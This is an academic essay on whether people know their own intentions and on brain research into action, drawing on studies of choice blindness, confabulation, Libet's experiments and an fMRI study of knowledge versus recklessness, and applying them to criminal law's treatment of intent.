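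Peacocke (2018), in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, defends both a special method and default trust. She argues that people can know what they intend by deciding what to do. Someone asked whether she intends to go to a party can think about the party, decide to go, and thereby know that she intends to, without searching her mind for an intention. Nobody else can learn her intention by making the decision for her. Peacocke attributes this knowledge to people's control over their own thinking, whereas an observational account would attribute it to evidence.

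Peacocke's explanation works best for a decision someone is making now. A defendant cannot settle what he intended eight months ago by making a decision in the witness box, so he has to rely on memory. She also does not claim that people always know their present attitudes. She imagines a parent who suddenly thinks "my son will never be good at math" and then wonders whether that was a belief or only a possibility she was entertaining.

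### Knowing without observing

Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A man pumping water does not watch his arm and conclude that he is pumping. She described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record does not match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list does not match, the mistake is in the shopping. Anscombe thought that a person's knowledge of his own action is like the list, since it sets out what is supposed to happen.

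Davidson replied with the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies but doubts that all ten will be legible. If they are, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing he was doing so. But he did know he was trying to, and that knowledge is what matters for many crimes.

Donnelly-Lazarov builds on Anscombe's idea. Most philosophers look for something shared by intending on Tuesday to make pancakes at the weekend and making them intentionally when the weekend comes. Donnelly-Lazarov proposes that "intention" is simply our word for an agent's non-observational knowledge of what he is doing. If she is right, criminal law is mistaken to treat intention as a state of mind that accompanies the act and that the defendant might then know about, because the intention is that knowledge itself.

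On this proposal, a man intends what he is doing only if he knows at the time that he is doing it, though he might misremember it later. The proposal is less convincing for an attacker in a rage who aims his knife accurately but could not have said at that moment what he was doing. It seems more natural to say that he had an aim and was too angry to notice it.

### Explaining one's own choices

Psychologists have mostly tested whether people know why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice,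 and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When they were later asked to name a detergent, they were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

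Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by naming whatever seems a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Some participants read a file about a woman, rated her, and said how much particular facts about her had affected their ratings. Others never saw the file and only guessed how such facts would affect them. The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were almost exactly right about what affected ratings of the woman's intelligence. But the raters' reports of what affected how much they liked her had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects, so they were no better than guesses.

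Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what a well-informed outsider would say. But their experiment measured the real effects by comparing group averages, so it could not show whether any particular person was right about herself. The stocking experiment can also be interpreted more favorably to the shoppers. A shopper might work from left to right and keep the latest pair if it seems at least as good as the others. Her impression of its quality would then be her real reason for choosing it, and its position would only explain why she had that impression.

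Nobody in the stocking experiment was wrong about her aim, which was to pick the best pair. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more about their own plans than observers do, and that someone may know whether he "was or was not pursuing a particular intention". Their conclusions therefore count against the idea that people have a special way of knowing what caused their choices, but mostly don't address whether people know their own aims.

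One experiment they review is more troubling for courts. In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who felt they had chosen to do so changed their views. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students reported their new opinions. A defendant who has come to see a killing differently could honestly make the same mistake about what he wanted at the time.

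### Switched choices

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons for choices they had not made. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

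The 120 participants objected immediately to only 13 per cent of the switches. Even after a later interview, the researchers counted no more than 26 per cent as detected. Some people who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked the dark hair of the woman in the photograph they were then given. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held was not smiling. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. *Choice Blindness* (2006) describes a similar trick in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of switches between jams or teas they had just tasted.

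*Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes* (2013), by Melanie Sauerland and colleagues, used a setting closer to a police interview. In the first experiment, 67 people answered 18 questions about rules they had broken. An interviewer then discussed four of each person's answers, two of which the experimenter had secretly altered. In the second, 37 people were interviewed a week after the questionnaire. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach altered people's ratings of how likeable various faces were in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014).

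People missed far fewer changes to their own history than to their choices of faces, and they often later recognized changes they had not mentioned at the time. The table includes two experiments from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different follow-up tests.

| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Not reported at the time | Still unrecognized or accepted afterwards |
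|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Choices between faces | 87% | At least 74% |
| Sagana and colleagues | Ratings of faces | 41% | 3% |
| *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes*, first experiment | Answers about misconduct | 15% | 10% |
| *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes*, after a week | Answers about misconduct | 36% | 3 cases |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Choices between colour photographs | 44% | 7% |
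| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Choices between faces | 40% | 26% |

Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice a switch and say nothing. They ran the task on a computer, measured people's pupils, and later asked them to pick out the altered trials. In the first experiment, people identified 83 per cent of the switches they had not mentioned. Their pupils also widened more when the wrong picture appeared than when the right one did, whether or not they reported the switch. Ten of the 41 participants never reported a switch. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway.

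These people knew what they had chosen and were going along with a strange task. The evidence is weaker for faces. People later identified only 29 per cent of the face switches they had not mentioned, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. Wider pupils can also reflect mental effort without awareness, as an earlier team suggested. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. A participant who sees a card slide across the table cannot blame a computer error, so he may be more likely to doubt his own memory. Choice blindness is therefore probably real, but less common than the first study implied.

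Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, argue that choice blindness is not just politeness, citing several studies that found no link between it and a wish to please. In a new variation, eighty people chose between faces by moving a mouse, and in some rounds the computer dragged the cursor towards the face they had not chosen. When it then showed them the face they had wanted, they rejected it 59 per cent of the time, apparently reasoning that if the cursor had gone to the wrong place, the face must be wrong as well.

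Vogel and colleagues conclude that intentions are sometimes too vague, or too weakly compared with results, to control what people accept. But the same people who had lost track of which face they preferred were good at telling that the cursor had not gone where they were trying to send it. Blame usually depends on something between a preference and an intended movement, such as whether a man swung a bottle in order to hit someone, and nobody in these experiments had an aim of that kind.

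### Carruthers and the speaking half of the brain

More strangely, people can be mistaken about what they are doing even as they do it. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. They showed one patient a chicken's claw on one side of his view, where only the left half of his brain received it, and a snowy scene on the other side, where only the right half did. His right hand picked a picture of a chicken, and his left hand picked a picture of a shovel. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow, and he explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

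When researchers flashed the word "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain, he stood up and began to leave. Asked where he was going, he said he was getting a Coke. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without intending to deceive.

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher, thinks everyone learns about their own intentions in roughly this way. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argued that people have a single system for understanding minds, which evolved for interpreting others and which they also use on themselves. It receives only sensory information, including mental images, feelings and the words people say silently to themselves. It has no direct access to beliefs, decisions or intentions, so people have to infer them. They do this so quickly that they don't notice, and they take their conclusions for direct knowledge.

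On this theory, a man who silently says "I'll burn it on Friday" has not made a decision by saying so. He infers from the words that he has decided, and they lead to action only if he also wants to do what he thinks he has decided to do. Duff took a similar view of such words, but Carruthers goes further and concludes that no intention is conscious in the strict sense. It would follow that, under a strict reading of the Model Penal Code, nobody has ever had a harmful result as his "conscious object". But the code need not be read that strictly, because a result can be someone's conscious object if he is aware of aiming at it, however his brain produced the awareness.

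One objection to Carruthers's theory is that people sometimes seem to know what they are thinking when no words or images are present. Russell Hurlburt gave people beepers that sounded at random times and asked them what was in their minds at each beep. Some often reported such thoughts. Carruthers can reply that they interpreted themselves too quickly to notice, which is consistent with his theory but makes it harder to test.

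On a rival view, people usually know their intentions directly and fall back on interpretation when direct knowledge fails. Carruthers objects that people who confabulate can't tell that they are doing anything unusual, which would be surprising if they normally knew their intentions directly. The split-brain patients support him, though their brains are very unusual, and the half that spoke could hardly have known about an instruction it never received. The experiments with switched pictures now support him less, because many people who invented reasons knew they were doing so.

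Even if Carruthers is right, people have much evidence about themselves that others lack. The warehouse owner can remember rehearsing the fire in his head, feeling relieved when he found the petrol, and picturing the watchman asleep. Others would still have good reason to trust his sincere account by default, as they trust what a woman says about a husband she knows well.

### Reasons, aims and trivial choices

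These experiments on whether people know why they act also bear on whether they know what they are trying to do, which matters in criminal law. Anscombe pointed out that we often find out what someone intends by asking why they are acting. If the owner explains that he barred the door "to keep him in", he gives both a reason and an aim, so if he is mistaken about that reason, he is also mistaken about his purpose.

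Most of the laboratory mistakes were not of this kind. The position of a stocking and the word "ocean" influenced people but were nobody's goal, and dark hair was a feature that someone claimed to like. The patient who said he was getting a Coke comes closest to being mistaken about his aim, but even he may have formed that intention as soon as he said it.

The choices were also trivial. Few people care which of two strangers is prettier, and someone who has to plan around a decision has more reason to remember it. The evidence on whether people notice more switches when a choice matters to them is mixed. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 per cent of switches, and others in which people were more likely to notice changes to opinions they held strongly. But in their own first experiment, offering some participants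 a chance to win money made no detectable difference. Hall and colleagues also reported in 2012 that most people accepted at least one reversed answer in a survey about moral questions, moments after giving the opposite answer.

These results suggest that a man who spent a week planning a fire probably knows what he was trying to achieve. They give less reason to think that someone who struck out in a quarrel knows what he intended, because he had no plan to remember and, by the time of his trial, will have heard several people describe what he must have been thinking.

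### Sincere denials and confessions

Someone can sincerely deny an intention that he had. The simplest explanation is a faulty memory, as with the students who forgot their old opinions. Sometimes the disagreement is only about words. The man with the knife may say that he "never meant it" because he did not want the victim dead, while admitting that he meant to injure him badly. Self-deception is the hardest case. Suppose the warehouse owner bars the door and tells himself he is keeping out thieves, but he leaves another door open to the street, and when the bar slips, he replaces it only after hearing the watchman move.

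A realist can say that the owner intended to trap the watchman, and so can Duff or an interpretationist, because the owner's behaviour fits that aim better than it fits his own account. This is much harder to say on Donnelly-Lazarov's view. The owner may also not count as acting purposely under the Model Penal Code, since an aim he has hidden from himself is not clearly a "conscious object". But if he was practically certain that the watchman would die, he killed him knowingly, whatever he told himself about the door. He can also be blamed morally, because he could have asked himself why he was leaving the other door open, and his failure to ask may have been a way of getting what he wanted.

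Courts are therefore right not to treat defendants as infallible about their own intentions. A denial deserves some weight, but jurors have to allow for the fact that the defendant has a reason to lie, and that even an honest defendant may have changed his view of what happened. What he said at the time, before he had a story to defend, is usually better evidence. Details that an outsider could not have guessed and that others can check, such as a message arranging for the watchman to have the night off, are usually better evidence too.

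Innocent people sometimes confess under police pressure, although a confession seems more trustworthy because it harms the person who makes it. Kassin et al. (2025) review the causes and effects of such false confessions, which can distort other evidence and make a conviction or a guilty plea more likely. A false confession to an intention can be harder to detect than a false confession to an act. If a suspect falsely says that he lit a fire that killed a watchman, investigators may find that he doesn't know where it started. But if he did light it and falsely agrees that he wanted the watchman dead, there may be nothing to check. An officer who keeps saying "you must have known he was in there" could lead him to confess to the state of mind that turns manslaughter into murder.

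The experiments on altered answers make this possibility more credible, particularly after a delay, although their participants faced no accusation and mostly discussed their recent answers to a questionnaire. Kassin and colleagues recommend that police record whole interviews from a neutral camera angle. Such recordings are useful for questions of intention because they show whether the suspect or the officer first put the intention into words.

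### Blame without privileged access

Most of what grading assumes about intentions could be true even if people had no special access to their own. Blood pressure is real, has a definite level and causes strokes, yet people cannot feel what theirs is. Intentions could likewise be real, distinct in kind and definite in content, and could cause actions, even if people often misjudged their own. The experiments rely on some of these assumptions. Johansson and colleagues could count a mistake only because each person had chosen one face over the other, and they say they do not doubt that people can form detailed intentions in advance.

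The assumption about content is the most open to doubt. Vogel and colleagues found that people who had wrongly rejected a face they wanted were less likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again. If a false report can change a preference so easily, the preference may not have been very definite to begin with. Where that happens with an intention, there may have been no precise intention for the person to be mistaken about.

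Blame does require people to have some knowledge of what they are doing. A law against killing can guide the warehouse owner only if he can recognize, before he strikes the match, that he is about to burn a building with a man inside. He does not need to know why the idea appeals to him or be able to describe his intention correctly a year later. Someone who cannot tell what he is doing while he does it, like the patient who stood up to "get a Coke", has no chance to stop himself for the right reason, and it would be unfair to blame him as if he had one.

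## Experiments on action and the brain: causes and kinds of mental state

If the warehouse owner remembers the watchman and puts his matches away, a thought seems to have changed what his body did. Criminal law assumes that thoughts can do this, because a threat of prison can deter only people whose reasons influence their behaviour. The law also assumes that people who act knowingly are in a different state of mind from those who act recklessly. Scientists have tested both assumptions, but one philosophical argument implies that intentions cannot cause actions, whatever the experimental results.

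### Whether an intention has anything left to do

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim did the most to develop this argument, known as the exclusion argument. Suppose that every bodily movement has a physical cause sufficient to produce it. The owner's arm moves because nerve signals contract its muscles, and earlier events in his brain produce those signals. Suppose also that his intention to light the match is something over and above these events. The physical events would then be enough to move his arm, and the intention would not be needed. The movement could still have two sufficient causes, as when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, but it is hard to believe that this happens whenever anyone moves.

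Humbach (2019), in *Neuroscience, Justice and the "Mental Causation" Fallacy*, uses similar reasoning to argue against criminal punishment. He argues that ordinary physical processes in the brain and nervous system explain behaviour without any need for mental causes. He attributes the belief in mental causes to the familiar fallacy of inferring that one thing caused another because it came first. He thinks that if offenders deserve punishment only because their mental states caused their crimes, society may have to treat the detention of dangerous people as a regrettable necessity rather than something they deserve.

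Some legal scholars, including Nita Farahany, have suggested that a wrongdoer can be responsible if he wanted to do what he did, even if that desire did not cause his action. Humbach replies that the law does not convict people as accomplices for secretly wishing for a crime. But such a person has done nothing, so the example does not quite answer the suggestion. The owner who wished the watchman dead and knocked over a lamp by accident is a better counterexample, because he did start the fire.

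The simplest reply to the exclusion argument is that the owner's intention is one of the events in his brain, so it cannot compete with them as a cause, just as the heat of the match does not compete with the motion of its molecules to light the petrol. But two people can presumably share an intention without having exactly the same brain activity, so it is not obvious which brain event the intention is.

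Stephen Yablo's reply avoids this difficulty. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson one, so its redness is a better candidate for the cause. Similarly, the exact pattern of activity in the owner's brain was enough to move his arm, but a slightly different pattern would have moved it too, provided he still intended to light the match. Without that intention, he would have left the match in the box, so the intention is a better candidate for the cause than the exact pattern.

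Humbach would not accept this reply because he follows Kim in holding that a real cause must produce its effect through something like a flow of energy. He points out that on sunny days the hands of his watch turn if and only if the sun crosses the sky, although neither moves the other. But James Woodward and other philosophers treat one thing as a cause of another if changing the first would change the second. By this test, the watch does not cause the sun's movement, because turning its hands would leave the sun where it is. Humbach's requirement also excludes some causes that courts recognize. A father who lets his baby starve transfers no energy to the child, but the law treats his failure to feed it as a cause of the death.

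In a second article, *Do Criminal Minds Cause Crime?* (2019), Humbach argues that even if mental states did cause actions, they would matter morally only if they were independent of physical laws. Otherwise, he says, what people do is only the latest product of causes that began long before they were born. This is the old argument that determinism rules out blame, and it would apply equally to a person whose thoughts plainly caused his actions. Morse answers that the law requires only that people be able to act for reasons. An owner who puts his matches away because he remembers the watchman has acted for a reason, whatever caused him to have a brain that remembers.

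### When a decision begins

An experiment that Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983 posed a more direct challenge. Participants watched a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that appears when researchers average the recordings from many movements. When people said that they had not planned ahead, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before their muscles moved, but they reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before. The movement therefore seemed to have begun in the brain about a third of a second before the person wanted to make it.

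Libet thought people could still cancel a movement after feeling the urge, so he did not conclude that they have no control over what they do. Later evidence partly supports him. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect the readiness potential and switch on a stop signal when it appeared. People could usually hold back if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement. The readiness potential therefore does not commit anyone to moving, at least until very late.

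The build-up may not be a decision at all. In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that it comes from averaging random fluctuations. In their model, a level of brain activity x changes in each small step of time Δt by

(I − kx) × Δt + random noise.

Here I is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without the noise, x would settle at I/k, which is below the threshold for starting a movement. People move when the noise happens to carry x over that threshold. This is more likely when activity is already high, so average activity rises smoothly in the moments before a movement. Similarly, average river levels would rise in the week before a flood even if the rain fell at random.

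On this account, people decide to move when activity crosses the threshold, near the time they report the urge. Schurger and his colleagues tested the idea by interrupting people with a click and asking them to move at once. The quickest responses tended to follow a slow build-up like the one Libet recorded, although nobody could have been preparing to respond to a click that came without warning.

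The times people report for their decisions are also doubtful. William Banks and Eve Isham played people a beep just after they pressed a button, which made the press seem to have happened slightly later than it did. When the beep came later, people gave a later time for their decision, so they must have worked out part of the answer afterwards. This fits the evidence that people often infer facts about their own minds without noticing.

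In 2021, Moritz Nicolai Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese combined the results of Libet-style experiments and found much the same order of events as Libet had. Although philosophers and lawyers have discussed Libet's result for forty years, only six studies had measured the gap that matters most, between the start of the brain activity and the reported intention, and the estimate of its size was very uncertain.

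In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported that they could use brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, from activity several seconds before people felt they had decided. This was much earlier than in Libet's experiments. However, the predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Activity that predicts a choice so weakly could reflect a slight leaning towards one button rather than a decision to press it.

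None of these people had a reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than another, or to prefer the left button to the right. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared such arbitrary choices with choices that mattered. Participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a button for one of them. In some rounds, their choice could send $1,000 to that charity and nothing to the other. In the rest, both charities would get $500 regardless. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered. This is a good reason not to apply Libet's result to a man deciding whether to burn a building. It does not prove that conscious thought caused the important decisions, since other unnoticed brain activity may have preceded them.

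The experiments also have limited bearing on guilty states of mind. In *What does recent neuroscience tell us about criminal responsibility?*, Maoz and Yaffe (2015) separate the guilty act, such as voluntarily taking someone's property, from the guilty mind, such as knowing that the owner has not given permission. An urge to flex a wrist is relevant to whether an act is voluntary, but it is not a belief or plan about anyone else. Alfred Mele has also pointed out that Libet's participants formed an important intention before the recording began, when they agreed to flex their wrists during the experiment. Nobody has shown that this intention had no effect, and without it they would probably have kept their hands still. This earlier intention is much more like the owner's decision on Tuesday to burn the warehouse on Friday than the urge is.

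### Changing intentions to change behaviour

Psychologists can change some people's intentions, leave other people's alone, and compare what the two groups do. Such experiments are better evidence for mental causes than the fact that intentions come before actions. Humbach's charge of fallacy would be fair if that fact were the only evidence.

In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 47 experiments in which researchers had randomly assigned people either to a programme that strengthened an intention, such as an intention to exercise, or to a comparison group. On average, the programmes strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a programme had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, and did more of the intended behaviour than about 64 per cent.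 The effect on behaviour was smaller when the behaviour was habitual or people had little control over it.

These figures support the view that intentions affect behaviour, though a programme can also work in other ways, such as by telling people where the gym is. Many of the studies also relied on self-reports. A strong intention is sometimes not enough. Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran asked students to read material about heart disease, which strengthened their intention to exercise. But only 35 per cent reported exercising in the following week, compared with 38 per cent of students who had not read it.

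A third group read the same material and also wrote down when and where they would exercise, and 91 per cent of them did. Peter Gollwitzer calls such a plan an implementation intention. It takes the form "if I am in this situation, I will do that", whereas an ordinary intention is just "I will do that". In 2006, he and Sheeran published a meta-analysis of 94 tests, which found that such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. In 2024, Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The effects were larger when people were strongly motivated and rehearsed their plans.

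Effects outside the laboratory can be much smaller than those in the exercise study. Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent employees of a large American company a reminder about free flu vaccinations at work. About 33 per cent of those who got an ordinary reminder had the vaccination, compared with about 37 per cent of those whose reminder included a space to write down a date and time. These figures come from clinic records rather than people's memories. The prompt to write a plan increased vaccination even though employees did not have to hand the plan in.

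The work on if-then plans also bears on whether intentions are a distinct kind of mental state. The students who made plans had read the same material as the second group and had no more reason to exercise, but they behaved very differently. Bratman's theory predicts this, since he held that an intention settles what to do and when, which a desire does not. Sinhababu could reply that the plan changed the students' beliefs about how to get what they wanted, or made them think of exercising at the right moment. The first reply is not very convincing, because students already know how to go for a run.

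A supporter of the exclusion argument could accept all these results, because anything that changes a person's intention also changes her brain, and no experiment can change one while holding the other fixed. The experiments test whether the states people describe as intentions make a difference to what they do, and the answer could have been no. They mostly concern exercise, diet and medical appointments, because it would be unethical to strengthen randomly chosen people's intentions to commit arson. But if planning helps people get to a clinic, there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't also help the owner arrive with petrol on Friday night.

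### One suitcase or five

Intentions could have effects even if the law divides mental states in the wrong places. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), including Morse, tested the law's division between knowledge and recklessness in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Jones, Montague and Yaffe, who also worked on the study, wrote in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (2020) that the distinction between knowing and reckless offenders might otherwise be "nothing more than a convenient fiction". The group had also designed experiments on the boundaries between purpose and knowledge and between recklessness and negligence, but chose to carry out only this one.

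Forty people from around Roanoke and Blacksburg in Virginia lay in a scanner and imagined carrying a suitcase through a checkpoint. In each of 125 rounds, they saw a picture of between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held "valuable content" such as documents or microchips. The researchers call this contraband, but they avoided the word with participants in case some refused to carry it on principle. Participants who agreed to carry a suitcase would get one at random, so the chance that it held contraband ranged from 20 per cent with five suitcases to 100 per cent with one. Another picture showed ten tunnels, up to eight of which had a guard, so the chance of a search ranged from zero to 80 per cent.

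Participants began each round with an imaginary $6,000. They gained $2,000 for getting contraband through, lost $4,000 if a guard found it, and lost $500 if the suitcase was empty. Refusing to carry a suitcase cost $1,500, and failing to choose cost $2,500. At the end, each person received 1 per cent of the total from one randomly chosen round, in real money. They never learned what had been in a suitcase or whether a guard had searched it, so one round's result could not influence the next.

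Half the participants always saw the guards before the suitcases, and the other half saw the suitcases first. The order affected their choices, although both groups had the same information by the time they decided. When four of the ten tunnels had guards, people who saw the guards first agreed to carry a suitcase 76 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for those who saw the suitcases first. With six guards, the figures were 40 and 59 per cent.

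Vilares and colleagues then trained a program to tell from the scans whether a person had just seen one suitcase or several. They used only rounds in which the person went on to carry a suitcase, and only the brain activity from when the suitcases appeared. The program used a statistical method called an elastic net, which selects a limited set of places in the brain whose combined activity predicts the answer. To avoid testing the program on data it had already learned from, the researchers split the data into five parts, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with different splits until they had 200 results. Jones and colleagues also describe a version of the test that trained the program on all but one participant and tested it on the one left out.

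| One suitcase compared with | Chance of contraband in the comparison | Correct when guards came first | Correct when suitcases came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two suitcases | 50% | 55.3% | 32.2% |
| Three suitcases | 33% | 79.6% | 35.3% |
| Four suitcases | 25% | 75.7% | 34.2% |
| Five suitcases | 20% | 71% | 32.1% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. When people saw the guards first, the program was much better than guessing at distinguishing certainty from a risk of 20, 25 or 33 per cent, but it could not reliably distinguish certainty from a risk of 50 per cent. When people saw the suitcases first, it failed at every comparison, scoring well below half. This can happen when a program learns from a small sample and the data kept back for testing differ from the rest. But programs trained on deliberately scrambled data usually did better, so a lack of signal may not fully explain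 the failure.

Jones and colleagues write that the program outperformed ordinary people, who are only slightly better than chance at telling knowing from reckless offenders. The comparison is unfair because the program chose between two answers, while people in the earlier experiments chose among five. If we count only the answers "reckless" and "knowing", people in the best of those experiments judged about two-thirds of the reckless stories correctly, which is close to the program's 71 per cent. The tasks also differed, since people read about someone else's state of mind, while the program used measurements from the person whose state of mind it was judging.

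### What the program may have detected

Vilares and colleagues conclude that knowledge and recklessness are associated with different brain states, at least in some conditions. But seeing one suitcase differs from seeing five in several ways, and the program could have used any of those differences to tell the two apart.

One possible explanation is what was on the screen. The reckless rounds showed more suitcases, and activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain helped to identify those rounds. The researchers point out that both groups saw the same pictures, so the pictures alone cannot explain why the program succeeded with one group and failed with the other. This is a good reply, although people may look at a picture differently when it contains the last piece of information they need.

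The value of the suitcase is harder to rule out. Suppose that there were no guards. A single suitcase then guaranteed a gain of $2,000. With five suitcases, a person had a one in five chance of gaining $2,000 and a four in five chance of losing $500, so the average result was

0.2 × $2,000 − 0.8 × $500 = $0.

The researchers report that the same brain areas appeared when they looked only at rounds without guards. That helps to show that the program was not simply detecting fear of a search, but one suitcase was still worth much more than five in those rounds. They also report that the areas remained after they removed effects of reward variability, but variability is different from average value. With no guards, certainty about the contents was good news, whereas a drug courier would not normally be glad to find out what was in his bag.

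The order of the pictures is the strongest evidence that the program detected something besides knowledge. Anyone who sees a single suitcase knows at once that it holds the contraband, whether or not she has seen the guards. If the program had detected that knowledge, it should have worked for both groups. Vilares and colleagues suggest that participants may have waited for all the information before working out the risks. In *Neuroscience and the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Categories*, Kuersten and Medaglia (2021) think it more plausible that the program detected part of the process of deciding whether to carry the suitcase. This fits the results well, because people who had already seen the guards could decide as soon as the suitcases appeared.

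Jones and colleagues prefer the explanation that the difference between knowledge and recklessness exists in both groups but is too subtle for fMRI to detect in one of them. This is possible, since each point in a scan combines the activity of more than 600,000 neurons. They also suggest that the distinction may matter less for offenders who have not thought about getting caught because they do not realize that their conduct is illegal. That goes well beyond the evidence, because participants who saw the suitcases first still learned about the guards before they decided, whereas an offender who is unaware of the law decides without thinking about getting caught.

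Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Kuersten and Medaglia complain that the researchers never asked participants how likely a suitcase was to hold contraband. They suspect that some participants misjudged this, partly because people in the earlier experiments confused knowing offenders with reckless ones. But seeing that the only suitcase must hold the contraband is much easier than applying a legal definition to a stranger. The program's failure to distinguish one suitcase from two also does not show that the participants could not. Their stronger point is that the researchers should have recorded these beliefs, and Jones and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain what each participant knew.

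The experiment also lacked much of what makes a person reckless in law. As Kuersten and Medaglia point out, whether a risk is "substantial and unjustifiable" is a judgement that others make about it, which a scanner could not find in the brain. A participant who carried an imaginary suitcase of microchips for money endangered nobody, so it is hard to call her risk unjustifiable. The scans also recorded her reaction to the picture, whereas what matters in law is what she was thinking when she acted. To support the idea that a moral element was present, Vilares and colleagues cite activity near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, an area that other studies link to moral decisions. But that area is active in many other tasks. Jones and colleagues similarly warn that a program can learn to recognize when people are looking at a sunset from activity in one region, without that region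 being a "sunset-viewing" part of the brain.

### Where the law draws its line

Even if the program detected degrees of certainty, the experiment did not test the boundary that matters in court. Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability generally counts as knowledge of an existing fact, such as what is in a bag, so courts have to distinguish a high probability from a merely substantial one. Nobody in the scanner faced a risk between 50 and 100 per cent. The closest comparison was between certainty and an even chance, which the program could not reliably tell apart. Vilares and colleagues suggest that the boundary may be blurred, or that certainty and uncertainty lie on a continuum.

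If knowledge and recklessness lie on a continuum, they could still be different, just as hot water differs from cold although no temperature divides them. But a court would have to choose a dividing point for practical reasons, and a scan could not show where it should be. The results in the table do not fit a simple continuum very well, since the program did better with three suitcases than with five. That may be chance, because each group had only twenty people.

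The result for five suitcases is also less surprising than it sounds. Jones and colleagues argue that, setting aside some philosophical complications, any psychological difference must come with a difference in the brain. If they are right, and people can tell one suitcase from five, their brains must respond differently to the two. The result shows that a scanner can detect this difference, which we already had good reason to think existed. And if the program had failed completely, the researchers could have said that fMRI was too coarse, as they did about the second group. It is therefore hard to say what result would have counted against the law's distinction.

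Jones and colleagues say that if knowledge and recklessness did not really differ, years of unequal sentences would have been unjust. They are right that unequal punishment requires a difference between the people punished. But people who are certain accept different bets and take different precautions from people who are unsure, and this is already evidence that their states of mind differ. Kuersten and Medaglia go further and argue that only psychological and behavioural research can establish whether the code's mental states exist, because the code defines them without mentioning the brain. This seems too strong. Doctors described diabetes by its symptoms long before they understood insulin, and biology later showed that they had been treating two diseases as one. Brain research could in principle reveal something similar about recklessness, though it would need a much finer measure than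 this one.

Vilares and colleagues recognize that their program depended on ordinary judgments about what people think. It could learn to identify "knowing" brains only because the researchers had first decided, by common sense, that a person who chose to carry the only suitcase knew what was in it. Duff makes the same point about identifying mental states with brain states. Vilares and colleagues also warn that forty people from one part of Virginia may not represent everyone, that nobody in the experiment risked prison, and that people outside a laboratory rarely know the exact odds. They say that no one should change the law because of a single study, and that verdicts would lose some legitimacy if juries deferred to a machine.

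### Reading intentions, words and memories

In 2007, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers that they had not yet seen. A program could identify their choice from activity in the front of the brain about 70 per cent of the time. This is better evidence about intentions than the suitcase study, because the people had settled on an action and were waiting to carry it out, and nothing on the screen revealed their choice. But the researchers supplied the two options, whereas a court usually has to work out what the options were.

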